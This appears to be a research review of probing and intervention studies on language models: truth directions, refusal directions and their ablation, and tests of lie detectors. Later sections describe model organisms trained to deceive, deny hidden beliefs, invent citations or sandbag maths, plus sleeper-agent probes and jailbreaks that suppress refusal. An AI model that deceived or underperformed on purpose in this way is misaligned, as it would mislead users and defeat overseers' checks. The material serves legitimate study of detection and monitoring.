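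Two-class probes, including difference in means and Bürger and colleagues' classifier, often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method did better. It trains three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, and converts their scores into three probabilities. It also uses every token instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until "Latvia", and the model may not carry the information through to the full stop. The comparison was uneven because the two-class probes were trained without invented statements and could label a statement "neither" only through an added rule for scores that fitted both labels or none.

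The "true" and "false" probes did not point in opposite directions, which they would have done if true and false were exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured this with the effective rank, which is 1 if two vectors lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It averaged 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe that read only the last token.

This doesn't have to mean that truth has a second dimension. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), with equal numbers of each. The direction from the average of the other two classes to the true statements is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for the false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). These are 143 degrees apart instead of 180, even though true and false lie at opposite ends of a line. The second dimension appears because both directions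 also point away from the invented statements.

In this example the extra dimension separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, rather than representing polarity as in Bürger and colleagues' account. Real models may work the same way. Brzezinka's probes separated real athletes from invented ones, apparently in part by the form of their names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is truthful. A monitor for false statements would need to distinguish recall from truth, because a model can recall a familiar name and still get the fact wrong.

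### Recalled facts and computed answers

Poulis and colleagues also wrote statements whose truth a model has to work out. Some required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others were equations with one, two or three operations, from "37 + 15 = 52" to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The false equations were wrong by at most 10, so that the errors weren't obvious.

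At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the locations of cities worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but its performance dropped sharply on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.82 on new ones. With two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", probes did almost perfectly, but a model can check that statement by recalling two facts, without counting. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. Performance began to fall when the lists reached three cities.

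By contrast, a probe trained on arithmetic equations with one operation did well on new equations of that kind and had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the statements about cities. So the directions for recalled facts and for answers that the model has to compute overlap somewhat. Probes did worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Those trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to facts and scored below 0.65 on equations with three operations.

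Asking the model to judge the statement helped probes trained on equations work on the city statements, but it did not make probes for easy tasks work on hard ones. With questions such as "Is the following correct?" in the prompt, probes trained on one-operation and two-operation equations had average AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96 on the city statements.

Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't computed (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the sentence, it doesn't represent whether the stated result is true, and no probe could read that from it. This can't fully explain the results, because the probe trained on five-city lists did find some information about those lists. That information seems to lie along a different direction from the one for simple facts. The harder statements were also longer, which may have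 affected the probes. The study covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of which reason in writing before they answer.

### How a conversation can reverse a truth direction

Most of these experiments present each statement without a surrounding conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding one in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activation at the answer and fitted a logistic regression probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. "Yes" was factual for half of the questions, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting that word.

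To summarise the results, they computed a margin

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the probe is reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the assistant gives two wrong answers. This was enough to make the margin negative for ordinary science questions. The probe might therefore have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. To prevent this, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labeling the factual answer as correct, so that a probe couldn't fit both versions just by tracking the expected answer.

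The researchers then used the improved probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the chatbot's replies were presented to it as its own. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

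Gemma's own answers became less accurate on the same topics:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science, either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

This is a serious problem for a lie detector that looks for answers the model represents as false. After the chakra conversation, the model gave wrong answers that the probe tended to score as factual, so such a detector would often miss them.

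Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma was more likely playing a part than changing its beliefs during the conversation, and three further experiments support this. When they presented an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which a belief would be unlikely to do. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin much of the way back, though it stayed negative. The margin changed much less when the assistant had only written a science-fiction story, about a civilisation inside the sun or a language model becoming conscious, than when it appeared to have endorsed strange ideas.

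The results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying the published one. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so greater scale doesn't seem to prevent it. In Qwen3 14B, the opposite-day exchange also reversed the probe, but the model answered the consciousness questions too inaccurately for the other tests to be very informative. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, and the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is less certain than the answer to a science question. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the reversal on those was complete in the model's own replies.

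### Separating the four readings

These experiments separate some of the possible readings of a truth probe but not others:

| What the probe might track | Test that separates them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth or likely wording | Negated statements (Marks and Tegmark) | Truth probes use more than likelihood |
| Truth or the answer an instruction demands | Opposite-day examples in training (Lampinen and colleagues) | The probe can learn to ignore the instruction |
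| Truth or the current speaker's view | Replayed conversations (Lampinen and colleagues) | The probe follows the speaker on the topic discussed |
| The model's belief or the current speaker's view | An argument with two sides (Lampinen and colleagues) | The probe follows the speaker, if beliefs don't change with every message |
| Truth or the model's belief | None of these | Unknown |
| Truth or common belief | None of these | Unknown |

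To separate truth from the model's belief, researchers need statements about which the model is wrong, since a probe for truth should disagree with the model there and a probe for belief should agree with it. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models very likely understood. This is sensible for finding a direction, but it makes truth and belief coincide. Using harder facts doesn't necessarily separate them, because a model might have learned nothing about those facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as an example. If a probe fails on such a statement, the model may be mistaken, it may have no belief, or the probe may be bad.

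High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts would be accurate and would depend entirely on the uncle, but he wouldn't believe them. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels, regardless of what the model does with the information. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore think that a representation should count as a belief only if the model also uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) develops this into four conditions: the representation should be accurate, be logically consistent, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does. Negation tests are relevant to the second condition, and tests of transfer between topics are relevant to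 the third.

It is even harder to rule out that a probe detects common belief, because such a probe would pass most of the same tests. Most people believe that Paris is in France and not in Australia, so a probe for common belief would handle negation correctly and transfer to any topic with uncontroversial facts. Testing on popular misconceptions would distinguish it from a probe for truth, but only if the statements are labeled correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" among Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, although it isn't clearly true. If a dataset labels such statements as true, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

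## Intervention experiments that test whether a direction affects behaviour

A probe can read information that the model never uses, because the weights of later layers can make them insensitive to the direction the probe reads. To test whether the model uses the information, an intervention experiment changes an activation while the model runs and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change.

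### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one.

For example, if $\hat v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the component of $h$ along $\hat v$ is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Ablation subtracts $3\hat v = (2.4, 1.8)$ from $h$ and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which has no component along $\hat v$. Steering by $2\hat v$ adds (1.6, 1.2) to $h$ and gives (4.6, 2.2), which raises the component to 5.

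Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by the amount that brings its component along $\hat v$ to zero. For example, the activation (1, −2) has a component of −0.4, so ablation adds $0.4\hat v$ to it. After ablation, a probe along $\hat v$ gives every input the same score.

Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If either of two directions is enough to make a model refuse a request, steering along one will cause refusals, but ablating it won't prevent them, because the other still works. Ablation can miss a direction that the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and that normally inactive parts of a network can take over when an intervention disrupts others.

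### Readable properties that a model does not need

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT relies most on the properties of words that are easiest to read from it. The study covered six properties, such as part of speech and whether a word begins a phrase.

A property can be readable along many directions, so ablating only one would not have been enough. "Amnesic Probing" therefore trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations, ablated the directions the classifier used, and repeated this with new classifiers until one could barely beat always guessing the most common label. The paper then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it originally did 94% of the time. Removing so many directions could harm predictions regardless of what they represented, so the paper also removed the same number of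 random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
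| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information (12 classes) lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-entry activations was almost as damaging as removing the chosen ones.

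Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can read a property without the model depending on it.

The removed directions might also have carried other information. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the part that predicts words. Its accuracy recovered fully when the removed property was part of speech (12 classes), but only to 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so in that case the ablation had also removed other information.

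BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests, which is why it scored 94%. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by less than one point, while removing information about part of speech (12 classes) lowered it to 33%. This second drop was largest for small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

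These results concern BERT's last layer, and a model may have already used a property in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts did more harm at layers 5 and 7 than at other layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the word visible, and probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. An ablation at one layer can therefore understate how much a model relies on a property. The method also leaves behind any information that a linear classifier can't detect.

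### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known case in which one direction passes both the steering and the ablation test. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions and selected one of these as the refusal direction. Ablating it throughout the model sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

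A model that produced nonsense would also stop refusing, so Arditi and colleagues checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. Ablating the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

The researchers chose this direction from many candidates by how much each one affected refusal on a small validation set, and then tested it on new instructions. Another direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might therefore not control refusal. The chosen direction also didn't account for every refusal. Even with it removed, the three Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of the requests in one benchmark when they had their default system prompt.

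In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found further directions by searching for vectors with the right effects on behaviour instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions that uses no negative coefficients. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basis of a cone of directions that promote refusal, then (0.8, 0.6) promotes it too, but (0.8, −0.6) need not. Some directions in the cones had weaker effects as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

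Ablating one basis direction of a cone can affect the others in later layers, even though the directions are perpendicular. Suppose a layer adds an activation's first entry to its second, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If someone ablates the first entry beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and outputs (0, 1), so the second entry of the output falls from 3 to 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

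They therefore applied a stricter test, which requires that ablating one direction not change the activations' cosine similarity to another at any layer. Several directions that passed still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these together increased the effect, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The combined effect would be surprising if all these directions were versions of one mechanism.

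*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) suggests why one direction can seem to control refusal even if there are several. The study computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and of requests that lack necessary details. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more like each other than like the rest. Yet steering along them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. When the study ablated directions, other components of refusal remained, so steering can make refusal look simpler than ablation does. The study attributes these results to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to each kind that shape the wording.

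### Harmfulness and refusal are different directions

Arditi and colleagues' examples differed in harmfulness, so their refusal direction might have represented harmfulness, which then led to refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tried to distinguish the two using requests on which models made mistakes. The study recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that mark the end of the instruction. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. The activations therefore seemed to reflect the request's harmfulness at the earlier token and the model's decision at the later one.

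Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not tell the two directions apart. The study therefore followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

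The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model judges a request, because a push towards refusing would favour "No". The evidence is weaker for the study's conclusion that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement, because a push towards refusing would produce "No" whether or not the judgement had changed.

The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In the study, some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the activations still indicated a harmful request. Monitoring the harmfulness direction might therefore catch prompts that monitoring the refusal direction could miss.

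### A persona that changes answers without the truth directions

The evidence from interventions is more mixed for truth directions. Marks and Tegmark changed how models labelled statements by shifting activations along these directions, but this doesn't show that the models' answers normally depend on them.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of falsehoods believed in 1500 were true, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. Truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements, much as Lampinen and colleagues' probe followed the speaker in a conversation.

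Ablating the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have undone most of the change if the shift along those directions had caused the new answers. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model labels true from 5% to 65%, removing 13% of that increase would still leave the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights.

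This result, published in November 2026, comes from one researcher, Ghosh, who tested only linear probes and is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. The models may hold the relevant information in a nonlinear form or in several places. The persona may also change the direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that models represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences were associated with differences in how well probes and steering worked. If personas also change how models represent truth, ablating a direction computed without the persona could leave much of that representation intact.

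In experiments like this, the persona may also make a model more willing to accept any false statement. *When role playing do models believe what they say* (2026) describes a test for this, which pairs falsehoods that people of the character's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. A model that plays the character well should accept only the first kind.

Ghosh's result is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's, because a shift along a truth direction could change an answer even if a persona changes answers through a different mechanism. But Ghosh's result weakens the case for treating the probe's reading as the reason for the answer.

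### Interventions outside the normal range

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Suppose activations normally have components between 2 and 6 along some direction, and a later neuron outputs zero unless the component exceeds 10. The neuron is normally inactive, but steering that adds 12 to the component would activate it. Any resulting change in behaviour would be little evidence of why the model normally behaves as it does. Ablation can have the same problem, since it sets the component to zero, which is also outside the normal range in this example.

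One precaution is to use the data to set the strength of the intervention. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding the full difference in means once, which moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one. Wollschläger and colleagues note that much larger additions stop a model from producing sensible text.

Another precaution is patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from a different input:

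$$h_B' = h_B + (\hat v \cdot h_A - \hat v \cdot h_B)\,\hat v$$

Here $h_B$ is the activation on the current input and $h_A$ is the activation on the other. The new component is always one that occurs naturally, but the whole activation may be unnatural because it combines parts from two inputs.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues built a small network to show how patching can go wrong. It turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes its output as

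$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, which reaches it through $h_3$. The entry $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The entry $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

Now take the direction $\hat v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which leaves out $h_3$. If the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along $\hat v$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the current activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the other input. The patch switched on $h_2$ because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, but someone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the network passes its input along $\hat v$.

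Ablation would seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion. Removing the component along $\hat v$ turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, and the output is also 0 for every other input. But ablating $h_1$ or $h_2$ separately doesn't change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name, which should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses a signal about which name comes first. An MLP layer in the middle of this process seemed to contribute very little, but they optimised a direction inside that layer so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. They also optimised a direction in the residual stream for the same purpose.

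| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A loss above 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average, and a negative loss means that its preference for the right name grew. One direction in the MLP had far more effect than the whole layer, which is a warning sign. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. After the patch, the layer's output separated the two name orders strongly and in the opposite way from normal, so the patch had pushed the output outside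 its usual range.

An MLP can have many such directions. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include all five developers of the method for optimising these directions, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include some of that variation.

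Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the toy network, the direction $h_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they used only the second vector to patch from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ looks illusory by this test.

That figure depends on leaving the vector at its length of about 0.45. They state that Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length one, and that this would strengthen the objection, but the arithmetic shows that rescaling weakens it. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), for which the output is 5. The misleading direction leads to the same rescaled vector, so it also gives 5. The rescaled test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, whose output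 depends on the activation along only one direction.

Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between good and misleading directions artificial in the toy network, because rotating its activation space would swap their roles. They argue that a real model is different, because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

Researchers also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that changes about 4% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as losing about half the preference, even though the prediction stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the prediction. The two groups agree on where the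 signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and changed about 70% of predictions through the residual stream, but only 4% through the MLP.

This concern matters most for directions that researchers find by optimising their effect on behaviour, because optimisation can use a dormant pathway as readily as one in normal use. It applies less to the original refusal direction, which comes from average activations in the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues found their additional directions by optimisation. They partly addressed the concern by finding text that lowered activations along one of these directions and also reduced refusals. This shows that inputs can change the model's activations along that direction, but not that the model relies on it when refusing an ordinary request.

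## Tests of lie detectors on models whose beliefs are known

A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones is not enough to detect lies. Testing a lie detector requires cases in which a model contradicts its own beliefs, along with similar cases in which it is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of such cases is the field's biggest obstacle.

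### Apparent lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. They compare models with animals to show what this excludes. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does it by instinct. A poker player's bluff does count as strategic, because the player bluffs for the sake of what it will make an opponent believe.

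An apparent lie by a language model may be more like a reflex, such as an opossum playing dead. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model has probably learned to react to the name without aiming to make her believe anything. To test this, researchers would have to vary what Alice seems to believe and see whether the model adapts its answers.

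A second possibility is that the model is role-playing. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all the documents were secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher.

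A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. If Gemini then calls itself Qwen, it contradicts its answers elsewhere, so a simple labelling procedure would count the claim as a lie. After the MASK scenarios, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought Gemini back to its own identity. After the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to bring Gemini back unless the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. The test isn't decisive, because an instruction to stop roleplaying applies more clearly to a model that was told to pretend.

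### Workarounds

One workaround is to look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play should count as a falsehood.

Researchers can also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a model writes "I will mislead the user", there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, and a detector could do well on such labels just by picking up language about deceiving people. Smith and colleagues accept the method for current models but not as a long-term solution.

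A third approach uses model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unwanted trait. Fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, but researchers still have to check that it also changed what the model believes. If the training also teaches the model to deny the belief, they can't check by asking it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender.

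Agents that use tools offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, but behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations. Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could confirm it without clear cases of strategic deception.

They also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled players compete at a bluffing game, and only one has the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. But a detector that had only learned which role in the game tends to lie would also help that player win.

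### Probes for triggers and instructed lies

The first probes of this kind were built and tested without establishing what the models believed. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models that several of them had helped train to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They built the probe from short question-and-answer pairs, then applied it to the model's activations on an ordinary prompt, just before the model responded. Smith and colleagues take this work to suggest that the triggered behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. If so, catching it is little evidence that a probe could catch a model that deceives for a purpose.

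In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on examples in which the same unfinished statement of fact follows either an honest or a deceptive system prompt, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. They then tested the probe on richer scenarios, such as a trading agent that conceals its use of inside information. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

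In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by setting the threshold as the original paper's code did, which differed from the method the paper described. The paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.

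The two thresholds can be far apart because long responses contribute more tokens to the pool. Suppose 90 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and 10 others have one token each, scoring 0.9. The short responses supply only 10 of the 9,010 tokens, so the 99th percentile is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags 10% of the responses instead of 1%. It also catches a deceptive response that scores 0.5, which a correctly set threshold would miss. Correcting the calibration lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

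### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without extra training. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about its objectives and training to the ordinary chat version, it falsely confessed on four, including to having a hidden objective.

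They therefore trained their own model organisms, using seven kinds of hidden behaviour and two Alibaba models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently, which left 13. Some organisms assumed that the user was a woman or a man and tailored their advice accordingly. Others invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, or did badly on maths questions asked in English but not in other languages.

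To make each organism, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its reply. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had a second model make small corrections, and trained the first model on the corrected responses without the system prompt. When a user asked a gender organism whether it knew their gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then replied that it had no such information.

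Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded every response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models to write that reasoning, so the models might have been reciting it. Second, they asked new questions in which the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned. For instance, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires "allée" for a female speaker and "allé" for a male one. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5, and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The researchers didn't expect 100%, since a model can often answer well without drawing on the belief. They ran this second check only on the gender and maths organisms, so the evidence for the other four kinds is weaker.

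The study compared four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The second, the study's own "did-you-lie" probe, reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the reply and judges whether the model lied.

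Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies, using about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. On the organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies by the same base models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest cases not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

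| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians. The judge reached 0.82 on the organisms, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53.

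The other detectors failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender system prompt instead of training it, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5. Both seem unable to detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop in score.

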